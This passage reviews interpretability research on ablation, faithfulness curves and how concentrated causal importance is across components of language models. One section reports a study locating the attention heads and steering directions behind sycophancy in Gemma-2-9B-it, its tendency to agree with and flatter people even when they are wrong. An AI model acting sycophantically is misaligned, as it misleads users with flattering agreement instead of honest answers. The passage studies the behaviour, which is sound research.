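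The benchmark also shows that measuring each edge exactly doesn't guarantee a good keep-k curve. On Qwen-2.5-0.5B, ranking edges by the measured effect of replacing them gave a CMD of 0.49 on the task with Alice and Bob, while gradient estimates scored as low as 0.01. The exact method used fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. But Mueller and colleagues point out that it also tests each edge separately, so it can miss interactions between edges.

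### Which model has the smaller circuit

The faithfulness target can determine which of two models looks simpler. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026), Elimadi compared two versions of GPT-2 small. Elimadi continued training both on the same ordinary text, but used adversarial training for part of the second version's training. This method adds small disturbances designed to make the model's predictions worse. Both versions choose the right name in over 99% of sentences like the one with Alice and Bob.

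Elimadi used a gradient estimate to rank the 32,491 edges of each model and kept the top k. The other edges took their values from a prompt with the two names swapped. The table shows faithfulness over 200 prompts.

| Edges kept | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
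| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 32,491 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a target of 70%, the standard model needs 512 edges and the adversarially trained model needs 1,000. At 85%, both need 1,000. At 90%, the standard model needs 4,000 edges while the adversarially trained model still needs 1,000, and at 95% they need 16,000 and 2,000, respectively.

The tail becomes visible in the last few per cent of recovered behaviour. In the standard model, the first 1,000 edges, about 3% of the total, recover 87% of the behaviour, and the next 15,000 recover another 11 percentage points. On average, each of these later edges adds about 1/120 as much as one of the first 1,000, but reaching 95% takes up to half of the model's edges. Someone who stopped at 85% would describe a circuit of 1,000 edges and miss the tail.

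These last points concern how strongly the model favours the right name. Swapping the names roughly reverses the logit difference, so the fully ablated model favours the wrong name about as strongly as the intact model favours the right one. A faithfulness of about 0.5 therefore means that neither name is favoured. With 512 edges, both models already favour the right name on average. A researcher who only wants to know how the model picks the name might reasonably accept a lower faithfulness target than one who wants to explain how strongly the model favours it.

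The exact ratios are less certain than the general pattern. The standard model's faithfulness is 89% at 2,000 edges, so one more percentage point would halve the number of edges it needs to reach the 90% target. The adversarially trained model passes 95% at 2,000 edges but falls back to 92% at 4,000. If the target required staying above 95% after reaching it, that model would need 8,000 edges, and the eightfold gap would shrink to twofold. Elimadi also tested only a few values of k, so the number of edges the standard model actually needs to reach 95% could be anywhere between 8,000 and 16,000.

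But all four adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's checks needed fewer edges than the standard model at 90% and 95%, and so did a model trained on a different collection of text. Elimadi tested only GPT-2 small, and this was the only task on which the two versions performed equally well.

The edge counts also depend on how the edges are ranked. Keeping only the highest-ranked edge gave a faithfulness of about −0.97 in both models, so they favored the wrong name almost three times as strongly as with everything ablated. Elimadi suspects that this happens because ranking by absolute size includes edges that work against the correct answer. This may also explain why the standard model's curve is nearly flat between 1,000 and 8,000 edges and then rises. A better ranking might reach the same faithfulness with fewer edges, so each count is an upper limit on how many are needed.

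### Eight components that reproduce a prediction

Keeping only the top contributors works badly for individual predictions. Oskin searched for better sets in the model with 46,080 components. At the position where the model makes its prediction, the search keeps a small set of MLP neurons and attention channels and zeroes all the others. The kept components recalculate their outputs from the remaining input, and the set counts as sufficient if the model's top prediction is still the same token.

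The search starts with the smallest set of top-ranked contributors whose removal changes the prediction. The median size of this set is 13. On 27% of predictions no such set exists, so the search starts with the larger set that accounts for 90% of the net total. Keeping only the starting set usually fails to preserve the prediction, because its members depend on components that have been set to zero. The search then finds the member whose contribution has fallen the most, adds back the components that supplied its input, and repeats this until the model predicts the original token again. Finally, it removes every component that isn't needed for that prediction.

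The median set has eight components, or 0.017% of the total. The sets found by the search reproduced the token in all 115 predictions, while the eight largest contributors did so in 7% and eight random components never did. A high-ranking component can be useless alone because its contribution depends on inputs from components ranked much lower. Larger sets had the same problem. When Oskin kept all the components that make up 90% of the net total, about 57 in this test, the margin still fell by about 11 logits, compared with 36 for a random set of the same size.

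A keep-k test can therefore fail for at least two reasons. The tail may supply much of the push towards the answer, or it may supply the inputs that the leading components need. The direct contributions are widely spread in the first case, but not necessarily in the second.

Several checks suggest that the small sets are not an artefact of the search:

- In 12% of the 150 predictions sampled, the model produced the right token at that position with every component zeroed, from the token's starting vector alone. Oskin excluded these, because any set would have seemed sufficient.
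- Adding more components doesn't guarantee success. Where the search failed, it had already built sets averaging 489 components.
- When Oskin kept the same components in a different context with a different answer, the model produced the original token only 7% of the time. The components respond to the text and don't simply write one fixed word.
- In a simpler version of the search, the median set had 16 components when Oskin zeroed the rest and 18 when a fixed linear map of each layer's input replaced them. The small size therefore doesn't depend on filling the position with zeros.

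The search can find different sets for the same prediction, so no single set is responsible for it. When Oskin ran the search again from random starting sets, it succeeded almost as often (85% of predictions against 89%), with the same median size. The two sets for a prediction typically had an overlap of only 0.31, and a fifth of the pairs shared no components. Two random sets of the same sizes would have an overlap of about 0.0004, so the searches tend to find some of the same components.

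The result also doesn't show that eight components produce the answer by themselves, because all the other positions run normally and any attention channels in the set can read information that thousands of other components have prepared there. The search checks every step against the known answer, so it shows that a sufficient set exists but gives no way to predict that set in advance. It may miss smaller sets, so eight is an upper limit on the number needed. A set passes if the original token still ranks first, even if it has lost most of its margin. This is a much weaker requirement than 95% faithfulness, so Oskin's count can't be compared directly with Elimadi's.

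### Sufficient sets of attention heads

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) found that several different sets of attention heads can also be sufficient for the same task. They gave each head in four Llama 3 models a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. They tuned all the gates together so that the model still predicted the right answers, with a slight pressure to close each gate. In that run, the model relied on the heads whose gates stayed open. They repeated this ten times for each task with different random seeds.

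On syntax questions, about a quarter of the heads had mostly open gates in a typical run. Between 68% and 73% had mostly open gates in at least one of the ten runs, but only 0.7% to 1.5% did in all ten. If a quarter of the heads had been chosen at random in each run, only about one head in a million would have appeared every time. The runs therefore share a small core of heads, but most of the heads in each set are replaceable. On maths problems, 18% to 38% of the heads had mostly open gates in every run, so there was less freedom to substitute one head for another.

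A single keep-k curve would not show this variety, because it is based on one ranking, which gives at most one sufficient set of each size. Repeating the search from different starting points, as both studies did, shows which components recur.

### Sufficient sets that the model can lose

A model with several sufficient sets may be able to lose one without much damage. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested this in a small model trained on children's stories. They designed the model to be easy to interpret, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block active at any position. For each of 16 prompts, they added neurons to a set until keeping only that set, with all other neurons zeroed, preserved at least 95% of the next word's probability. They found such a set within a limit of 50 neurons for 15 of the prompts, and the median set had 12.

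They also removed neurons from the same sets. The table shows five of the prompts.

| Next word | Intact probability | Neurons kept to preserve 95% of it | Share left after removing those neurons | Neurons removed to leave 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mirror | 99.9% | 3 | 90% | over 50 |
| treasure | 91.7% | 12 | 61% | 37 |
| eat | 98.3% | 11 | 20% | 11 |
| table | 98.8% | 19 | 0.8% | 4 |
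| cry | 83.8% | 15 | 0.9% | 3 |

The three neurons for "mirror" can reproduce the prediction, but the prediction hardly seems to depend on them. For "table" and "cry", removing three or four neurons is enough to ruin the prediction, while reproducing it takes 15 or 19. So the same model can be closer to an OR arrangement on one prompt and closer to an AND arrangement on another. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the results for words like "mirror" to redundant pathways that support the same word.

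Probability understates how much the three neurons matter. Measured as the logarithm of the odds, a probability of 99.9% is a lead of about 6.9 over all other words combined. Removing the three neurons reduces the lead to about 2.2, which is still a probability of 90%. The neurons therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the lead, and the model still predicts the same word because the lead was so large. Keeping only these neurons gives a lead of 3.2, less than half the original.

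These figures could arise without one pathway replacing another. If contributions to the lead were additive, the figures would fit a model that still gave "mirror" a probability of about 18% (between 10% and 25%, given the rounding) with every MLP neuron zeroed. The true probability seems likely to be lower, since the model has a whole vocabulary to choose from. If it is, the three neurons and the rest overlap in what they can do. Measuring the lead with all the neurons zeroed would show whether they do.

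### Text-detection neurons in BERT

In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) describe a signal that is "easy to inject, hard to erase". They ran human-written and AI-written texts through BERT and collected 9,216 numbers from its residual stream, 768 from each of its 12 layers. They call these numbers neurons, although they aren't MLP neurons. A linear classifier used all 9,216 to classify each text as written by a person or an AI.

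For each of six AI text generators, researchers found 45 to 62 neurons that were consistently useful for detecting its writing. A new classifier trained on these alone was 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for the original classifier, which used all the neurons. But replacing the selected neurons with their average values lowered the original classifier's accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of the generators, and by 1.06 points for the sixth, Cohere.

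Copying the selected neurons' values from AI-written texts into human ones changed the original classifier's output 10 to 16 times as often as copying the values of the same number of random neurons. But the output changed for only 1% to 8% of the human texts. This shows that the classifier uses these neurons, but it is weak evidence that they are sufficient to control its decision. The evidence for sufficiency is the accuracy of the new classifier, which learned to rely on these neurons because it had no others.

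Nothing in this experiment can compensate for a missing neuron, because Blicharz and Grunwald edited the neurons' recorded values after BERT had finished running. The classifier can't compensate either, since its score before conversion to a probability is a weighted sum of those values. The other 9,000 or so neurons already contained enough information to outweigh the selected ones. A set of neurons can therefore be sufficient for a retrained classifier and unnecessary for the original one, even when every contribution adds exactly. To support a claim about how an unmodified model works, the keep and remove tests should use the same model and output measure.

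### Four runs instead of one

A more complete test divides the components within a stated scope into the leading ones and the tail, then keeps or removes each group. This gives four runs: keep both, keep only the leading components, keep only the tail, and keep neither. If the behaviour is worth a margin of 4, the simplest outcomes are:

| Arrangement | Keep both | Keep leading only | Keep tail only | Keep neither |
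|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leading components do all the work | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Each group adds half | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Either group is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both groups are needed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The tail does all the work | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Ordinary top-k ablation compares the intact model with a run that keeps only the tail. The result is the same whether the model needs only the leading components or needs both groups, so it doesn't show whether the tail matters. Keeping only the leading components separates these two cases, but on its own it can't distinguish a model that needs only the leading components from one in which either group is enough. The run with neither group provides the baseline for faithfulness and shows which predictions the model can make without any of the components under test.

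Shilov and colleagues' experiment on the six neurons that favour vowel-initial words after "an" comes close to this design. Keeping the six while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in their layers barely changed the predictions, but removing the six made the predictions much worse, whether or not the others were kept. Within those layers, nearly all of the useful contribution to these predictions therefore comes from the six neurons.

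If the tail can produce the behaviour alone, it may already have been doing so in the intact model, or it may have taken over only after the ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues address this by holding some later components at their values from the intact run, so that they can't respond to the ablation. In GPT-2 small, on the task with Alice and Bob, ordinary replacement gave a score of 0.14 to the heads that normally copy the right name and 0.74 to their backups. Averaging over different choices of components to hold fixed gave the usual heads 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

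## How concentrated importance is in the models measured so far

In some measurements, a few hundred neurons account for nearly all of a behaviour, while in others the ten leading attention heads have almost no effect. These results are hard to compare because researchers used different components, totals and kinds of text. The models in the main cases have 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, so results may differ for much larger models.

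### A few hundred neurons for singular and plural verbs

The clearest case of concentration is subject–verb agreement. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B beginnings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", not "has". They measured the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. For each of four sentence templates, they ranked MLP neurons on 300 sentence pairs and tested them on 40 others.

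Arora and colleagues report that about 100 neurons are enough to control the model's choice. With about 200, faithfulness was close to 1 when they kept only those neurons and close to 0 when they removed them, so the set is nearly sufficient and nearly necessary. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and they count each one separately at every token position, so 200 is about 0.007% of the total in a six-token sentence.

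These neurons account for only part of what the model does to predict "have". A neuron that promotes verbs in general raises "have" and "has" equally, so the measure doesn't count it. Arora and colleagues also set the other MLP neurons to their average activations, which can still carry information common to all the sentences. The attention heads ran normally.

Within the set, importance is fairly spread out. An appendix lists about 100 of the highest-scoring neurons, ranked by an older method, for sentences like the one about the secretaries. The strongest scores 0.52, the tenth about 0.20 and the weakest 0.03. Ignoring signs, the top ten have about 30% of the list's total, close to the 33% that the top tenth would have if the scores followed an exponential distribution.

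The connections between neurons are much less sparse than the neurons themselves. When Arora and colleagues started with the top 1,000 neurons and removed the weakest connections between them, they needed to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

### Four blocks for sooner or later rewards

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, such as $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years. They treated each attention block and each MLP block as one component, for a total of 72 across the model's 36 layers. They used 71 pairs of prompts with different time horizons and swapped one component's output at a time between the prompts in each pair. On their scale, an effect of 1 means that the swap changed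 the choice as much as switching prompts would.

Inserting the output of layer 24's attention block from the other prompt had the largest effect, about 0.56. The next largest effects came from the attention block in layer 21 (0.31) and the MLP blocks in layers 35 (0.27) and 31 (0.24). The paper describes these four as clearly separated from a "long tail of modest contributors" and attributes most of the causal effect to them.

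The figures support the claim about layer 24 better than the claim about a group of four. According to the paper, the fifth component has about half the effect of the first. Half of the first component's 0.56 is 0.28, which is more than the fourth component's 0.24. However, the ranking averages two directions of exchange, and on that average the fifth component would score about 0.18. This is lower than the fourth component's score, but the drop from fourth to fifth is no larger than the drop from first to second.

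The four effects also add up to 1.38, more than the whole effect, so they can't be shares of it. The researchers would need to replace all four at once to measure their combined effect.

A second experiment in the same paper shows that the causal importance behind one answer can be partly concentrated and partly spread out. The model had to say whether a goal, such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef, was short-term or long-term. Three attention blocks, in layers 24, 26 and 30, could each restore roughly a third of the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, mainly by promoting the right answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found no single block mainly responsible for suppressing the wrong answer, and concluded that the suppression came from many small contributions.

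### Ten heads with little effect on sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with people even when they are wrong. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied it by instructing Gemma-2-9B-it to play one of three agreeable characters in 948 situations involving social pressure. They zeroed attention heads and used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's next-token predictions changed.

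| Character | Top 6 heads: joint effect | Top 6: sum of single effects | Top 10 heads: joint effect | Top 10: sum of single effects | Top 10 as a share of the full-layer effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.070 | 0.072 | 4.4% |
| Flattering | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.052 | 0.035 | 1.6% |
| Conflict-avoiding | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.061 | 0.048 | 1.7% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the model's sycophancy is distributed. The last column seems to support this, but whether it does depends on what they mean by the full-layer effect. Elsewhere in the paper, they measure it by zeroing a layer's entire output at the last token. This appears to erase the whole residual stream at that token, including everything earlier layers have written. Ablating ten heads would do only a small fraction of that damage, even if they were the most important heads in the model.

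The joint effects are also small in absolute terms. Shilov and colleagues require a divergence of at least 0.7 to call a group of neurons necessary, ten times the largest effect in the table. By that standard, these ten heads aren't necessary for what the model outputs next, but this doesn't show that importance is evenly spread. Jain and colleagues tested 96 heads in six of the model's 42 layers and no MLP neurons, so a few untested components could still matter a lot.

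They attribute the small joint effect of the top six heads to compensation, but the measure could produce the same pattern without any. When predictions change only slightly, the divergence is approximately

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}_p(\Delta z)$$

where Δz is the change in each token's logit and the variance weights tokens by their original probabilities, p. If removing one head changes the logits by u and removing another changes them by v, and the changes simply add, removing both gives

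$$D(u+v) \approx D(u) + D(v) + \operatorname{Cov}_p(u,v)$$

When two heads push the logits in opposite directions, ablating them together gives a lower divergence than the sum from ablating them separately. If six heads made identical changes to the logits, the joint divergence would be six times the sum. A ratio of joint divergence to sum below 1 could mean compensation or just opposing heads. Measuring changes in the logits would help distinguish these explanations.

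The table also shows that the result depends heavily on k. Ablating ten heads has 12 to 22 times the joint effect of ablating six. With only six, the estimated share would have been 0.4% or less.

The same behaviour looks far more concentrated in a different test. Jain and colleagues compared the residual stream in layer 18 with and without each character's instructions, and found the eight directions along which it changed most. Adding the flattering character's change along these directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift in behaviour, on average. But removing up to 32 such directions from runs with the instructions caused at most 6% of the full-layer damage, for any character and layer. So a few directions can be enough to induce a behaviour even if the behaviour doesn't depend on them.

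### One dominant head and forty that look unimportant

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* measures how much removing each attention head raises a model's loss, and compares the results for different tokens. It covers four models that write out their reasoning on maths problems before giving an answer. When the loss is measured only on the final answer, one head accounts for 97% of the total importance in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 99.6% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Both models were trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. In two similar models without this training, the top head accounts for 26% in one and 60% in the other.

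Importance looks more concentrated on final-answer tokens than in almost any other result, but the test is extremely easy. The model has usually already stated the answer in its reasoning and only has to copy it. The intact models' loss on these tokens is between 0.0001 and 0.004. Most heads can be removed without disrupting the copying, so a head whose removal damages the whole model accounts for nearly all the measured importance.

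The same study found that heads near the bottom of a ranking matter too. It scored heads on the reasoning itself and removed the lowest-ranked ones first. Removing 40 of the 336 heads (12%) halved the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy. The other three models lost half their accuracy once 13% to 15% of their heads were removed. The models still gave their answers in a usable format, so they had lost some ability to solve the problems.

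Neither result shows how much of the reasoning depends on the leading head, because the 40 heads may be partly redundant and small errors accumulate over a long chain of tokens. But the result rules out the idea that the highest-ranked heads do all the reasoning and the lowest-ranked ones can be removed without harm.

### How often small groups of neurons explain a prediction

All these researchers chose a behaviour and then looked for components. Shilov and colleagues, who found the six neurons that favour vowel-initial words after "an", started with neurons instead. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer. They then grouped neurons that ranked highly on the same prompts unusually often, and tested groups of up to 128 neurons on millions of new prompts.

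A group explains the contribution of one or more layers to a prediction if it passes three tests:

- Removing the group's neurons in those layers changes the prediction by a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers also changes it by at least 0.7. This test spares a few "always-on" neurons, which are among the five most influential in their layer on more than 20% of prompts.
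- Keeping only the group and the always-on neurons in those layers changes it by at most 0.2.

| Requirement | Share of new prompts |
|---|---|
| Up to 128 neurons, at least 1 layer explained | 10.3% |
| Up to 128 neurons, at least 4 layers explained | 8.7% |
| Up to 128 neurons, at least 12 layers explained | 3.3% |
| Up to 16 neurons, at least 1 layer explained | 6.7% |
| Up to 16 neurons, at least 8 layers explained | 2.5% |

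With thousands of groups and many combinations of layers, some will pass by luck. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons between groups within each layer, which kept the groups' sizes and layers the same. In a separate run of one million prompts, the original groups covered 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91%. This is a demanding baseline because the shuffled groups still consist of neurons that matter on some prompts, and any group containing a neuron that is enough by itself would also pass.

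Even for a prompt in the 3.3% row, the results explain only part of the model's computation. The model has 32 layers, and all the attention heads and the MLP blocks outside the tested layers ran normally. Shilov and colleagues intervened only at the last token, so the groups could use information that the rest of the model had computed at earlier positions.

The 10.3% isn't an upper limit either. The method can miss a group if the prompts contain too few examples of its behaviour, or if the gradient estimate overlooks some of its neurons. Each run of the grouping algorithm also puts a neuron in only one group, although the neuron may take part in several behaviours. Shilov and colleagues repeated the grouping at six levels of detail to reduce this problem. Using 14 levels raised coverage only to 10.37%, so further gains would probably require other changes.

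The results also don't show that importance is spread out on the other 90% of prompts. The second test requires the prediction to depend on the MLP neurons in the chosen layers. If the prediction survives without them, no group can pass, however concentrated the contributions are.

### Comparing the cases

| Source | Behaviour | Component | Leading components | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Singular or plural verb | Neuron at one position | About 200 | Nearly all of the logit difference, whether kept or removed |
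| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Sooner or later reward | Whole attention or MLP block | 4 of 72 | Effects of 0.24 to 0.56 each, with no joint figure |
| Jain and colleagues | Sycophancy | Attention head | 10 of 96 tested | 1.6% to 4.4% of the damage from zeroing a layer's output |
| *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* | Final answer after reasoning | Attention head | 1 of 336 or 784 | 97% or 99.6% of the summed single effects |
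| Shilov and colleagues | Any next token | Group of MLP neurons | Up to 128 neurons | At least one layer explained on 10.3% of prompts |

The last column contains five different quantities, so the rows can't be ranked by concentration. The rows differ at least partly because researchers set up their experiments differently.

**Size of the components.** The four blocks in the temporal preference study contain many neurons, since two of them are MLP blocks that together hold one in 18 of the model's MLP neurons. Importance within those two blocks could be concentrated in ten neurons or spread over thousands.

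Even components of similar size can give very different counts. When Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test using the individual numbers that each MLP block writes to the residual stream, they needed about 100 times as many numbers as neurons. Each neuron writes to thousands of these numbers, so a change that involves few neurons can affect nearly all the numbers.

A search over mixed component types can also select mostly one type. When Yan and colleagues searched GPT-2 medium's 384 heads and 24,576 "neurons" together, the search selected almost only neurons. (These may be the numbers that MLP blocks write, not neurons in the usual sense, because the model has 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers, and 24 × 1,024 = 24,576.) They then replaced neurons with whole MLP blocks so that the search would find both types, and applied this version to LLaMA-13B.

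Very small components may be impossible to rank. In the smaller of the two models that learned from a larger one, removing one neuron typically changed the loss over the reasoning by about a quarter of the measurement error. Neuron rankings from two halves of the data had a correlation of just 0.06. The correlation reached 0.78 only when neurons were removed in groups of about 100. The fragility paper concludes that importance can't be measured for single neurons, but a few strong ones could still stand out, because a correlation across many neurons mostly reflects the many weak ones.

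The paper also argues that neurons' effects cancel. Removing 100 neurons together raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups, although the changes in loss from removing each neuron alone added up to a negative number in all 50. Since those individual changes are smaller than the measurement error, their sums may be mostly error.

**Templates and ordinary text.** Pairs of sentences that differ in one word isolate one decision for study, but they leave out most of what the model needs to produce the sentence. When Arora and colleagues ranked neurons without the paired sentences, they again found small sets. But they tested the neurons on the same templates, so the result doesn't show that agreement in ordinary text depends on equally few neurons.

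Each prediction can depend on only a few components while many predictions together depend on many, because the components differ from prompt to prompt. Oskin's median of 53 components describes individual predictions, but the 200 agreement neurons come from scores averaged over 300 pairs of similar sentences. Li and Subramani found that only about 4% of an example's top neurons belonged to the set for its task. A loss averaged over a long chain of reasoning combines even more varied predictions, which could make importance look more spread out than it is at any one token.

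The kind of average also affects the scores. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) bases each head's score on the median loss after removing it, because removal sometimes causes very large losses on a few examples. The median makes the ranking more stable, but it can give a score near zero to a head that is essential on a small share of prompts. Models also differed under this method, since most heads in the middle layers of one model scored near zero, while importance in a Mistral model was more uniform.

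Studies of concentration tend to start with behaviours that earlier work has traced to a few components. Subject–verb agreement was a standard benchmark before Arora and colleagues used it. Shilov and colleagues added nearly half a million prompts for behaviours known to depend on few neurons. These prompts made up about 5% of the data they used to find groups.

Their results suggest that such behaviours are unrepresentative. They used a language model to sort the groups of neurons by function, but warned that its labels may be wrong. Common phrases accounted for 31% of the prompts that these groups explained, suppressing particular words for about 20%, formatting for about 19% and grammar for 15%. Retrieving facts, copying from the prompt and calculating together accounted for only 2.9%, which is well under 1% of all the prompts tested. These are among the abilities that ablation studies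 examine most often, but the small groups found by this method rarely explain them in ordinary text.

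## From a set of important components to a single mechanism

The few components at the top of a ranking could belong to several unrelated mechanisms, even if removing them does more damage than any control and keeping only them preserves most of a behaviour.

A set of components is one mechanism if its members carry out steps that a researcher can identify, if the steps depend on one another, and if the same arrangement of steps handles the behaviour's different inputs. One example is copying, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies in models that must continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with D. Earlier work found that transformers do this in two steps. A previous-token head records at each position which token came before it, so the position of D holds the record "C came before". An induction head at the final C then attends to a position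 with that record and copies the token there. The second step uses the result of the first, and both work the same way for any tokens.

The drop from removing both heads doesn't show whether one head uses the other's output. Copying would fail just as completely if the heads worked independently, with one copying common words and the other copying rare ones.

### Fifty types of prompt

Averaging over prompts can make several sets of components look like one. Suppose a behaviour covers 50 equally common types of prompt. Four shared components each add 0.5 to the margin on every prompt. Each type also has four private components, which each add 0.5 on prompts of that type and nothing on others. There are 204 components in total, and the margin is 4 on every prompt.

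| Prompt type | Each shared component | Each private component of type 1 | Each private component of type 2 | Each private component of type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average over all 50 types | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The bottom row alone shows four leading components and a tail of 200, each with one-fiftieth the strength of a leading component. The four leading components supply half of the average margin, and it takes 164 components to reach 90% of it. On any single prompt, though, only eight components have any effect, four shared and four private, and all eight matter equally.

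A different model could have the same bottom row. If its 200 weaker components each added 0.01 on every prompt, the average margin would fall in the same way as the researcher removed components from the top of the ranking. The full table shows the difference between the two models. In the first, a private component adds 0.5 on 2% of prompts and nothing on the rest, so its standard deviation across prompts is seven times its mean, while the standard deviation of each weaker component in the second model is zero. A researcher who doesn't know the prompt types in advance can group prompts whose rows have the same active components.

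The table still doesn't show how many mechanisms there are. The private components might recognise the type of prompt and pass the result to the shared ones, which would make this one mechanism with 50 different first steps. Alternatively, all eight components might add to the answer independently. Ablating a type's private components can help distinguish these cases. The type's margin would fall from 4 to 0 if the shared components depend on the private ones, but only to 2 if they don't.

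### One circuit for two tasks

The low reuse of neurons across examples suggests that real models also have components that matter only on some prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested the effect of pooling by mixing two tasks. One was addition. The other was to name the contents of one box after reading a list of which object was in which box. They computed gradient-based scores for the connections between components in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged the scores over each dataset, and kept the top 5% of connections.

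| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task's prompts, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. It is largely a combination of the two single-task circuits. Of its connections, 28% appear in both of them, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. A faithful circuit can therefore contain more than one mechanism, and we could not tell this from its faithfulness score.

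Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of four tasks, such as a three-person version of the Alice and Bob task, and found a circuit for each variant. In 136 comparisons between two variants, they tested each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. Both circuits remained faithful in 43 comparisons, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. In one model, the circuit for naming the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth object.

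The best evidence for separate mechanisms is the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred to the other variant. When only one circuit transfers, one variant may need everything the other needs and something more. Every circuit also had the same number of connections, so the circuit for a harder variant may be missing some that it needs.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Arithmetic is a good test of the fourth premise because researchers have studied closely what the important neurons do. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave Llama3-8B problems such as "226 − 68 =" and applied resample ablation to one component at a time. They found that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer.

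They next ranked the neurons in those blocks by their average effect, separately for each of the four operators. Faithfulness was high when they kept only the top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of the neurons there, and set the others to their average values. Taken alone, this result suggests that the model has a compact arithmetic algorithm.

The individual neurons, however, look like what Nikankin and colleagues call a "bag of heuristics". One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a particular remainder. None of them alone identifies 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but each raises its logit slightly, and together they make it the top prediction.

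To check how common such neurons are, Nikankin and colleagues compared the problems that activated each neuron most with the problems that fitted a given pattern. If the overlap exceeded 0.6, they counted the neuron as a heuristic of that type. They classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator this way.

They then zeroed all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Part of this difference comes from how the neurons were classified, since zeroing a neuron that is barely active on a problem can't have much effect on it. But the fall on matching problems shows that the model uses these neurons, and the remaining accuracy suggests that other heuristics still support the answer.

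A second test chose neurons for each problem separately. Nikankin and colleagues used the two numbers and the correct answer to work out which heuristics should apply, then removed neurons with those heuristics. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose heuristics didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer chosen this way was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

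The model's mistakes fit this account too. Problems it got wrong had slightly more matching heuristic neurons than problems it got right, but their combined contribution to the correct answer was smaller.

Whether all this is one mechanism depends on how strictly one applies the conditions above. Most of the neurons have an identifiable role. Some respond to a single operand and pass information to later layers, but many directly promote the answer without depending on one another, so their contributions are redundant, much like those of the neurons that follow "an". The model combines these contributions in the same way for every problem, but different problems use different neurons. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to that operator. So the model may have one general method for arithmetic, but the neurons at the top of an averaged ranking don't form a single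 procedure that runs on every problem.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes something closer to a single procedure. When asked questions such as "What is six months after August?", Llama-3.1-8B appears to add 6 to 8, August's number, and then convert 14 into February. The model represents the months in a circle, so it could in principle answer by moving six steps round it instead.

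They found a small group of directions in the residual stream that carries the result at the last token, and copied its contents from one question to another. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February", as predicted, about as often as it answers month questions correctly without intervention. Copying from a question about months into an addition produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

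This experiment also shows where some of the model's mistakes occur. When the model wrongly answered questions such as "What is twenty months after October?", the copied result was still the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the addition had worked, so the error came from the conversion.

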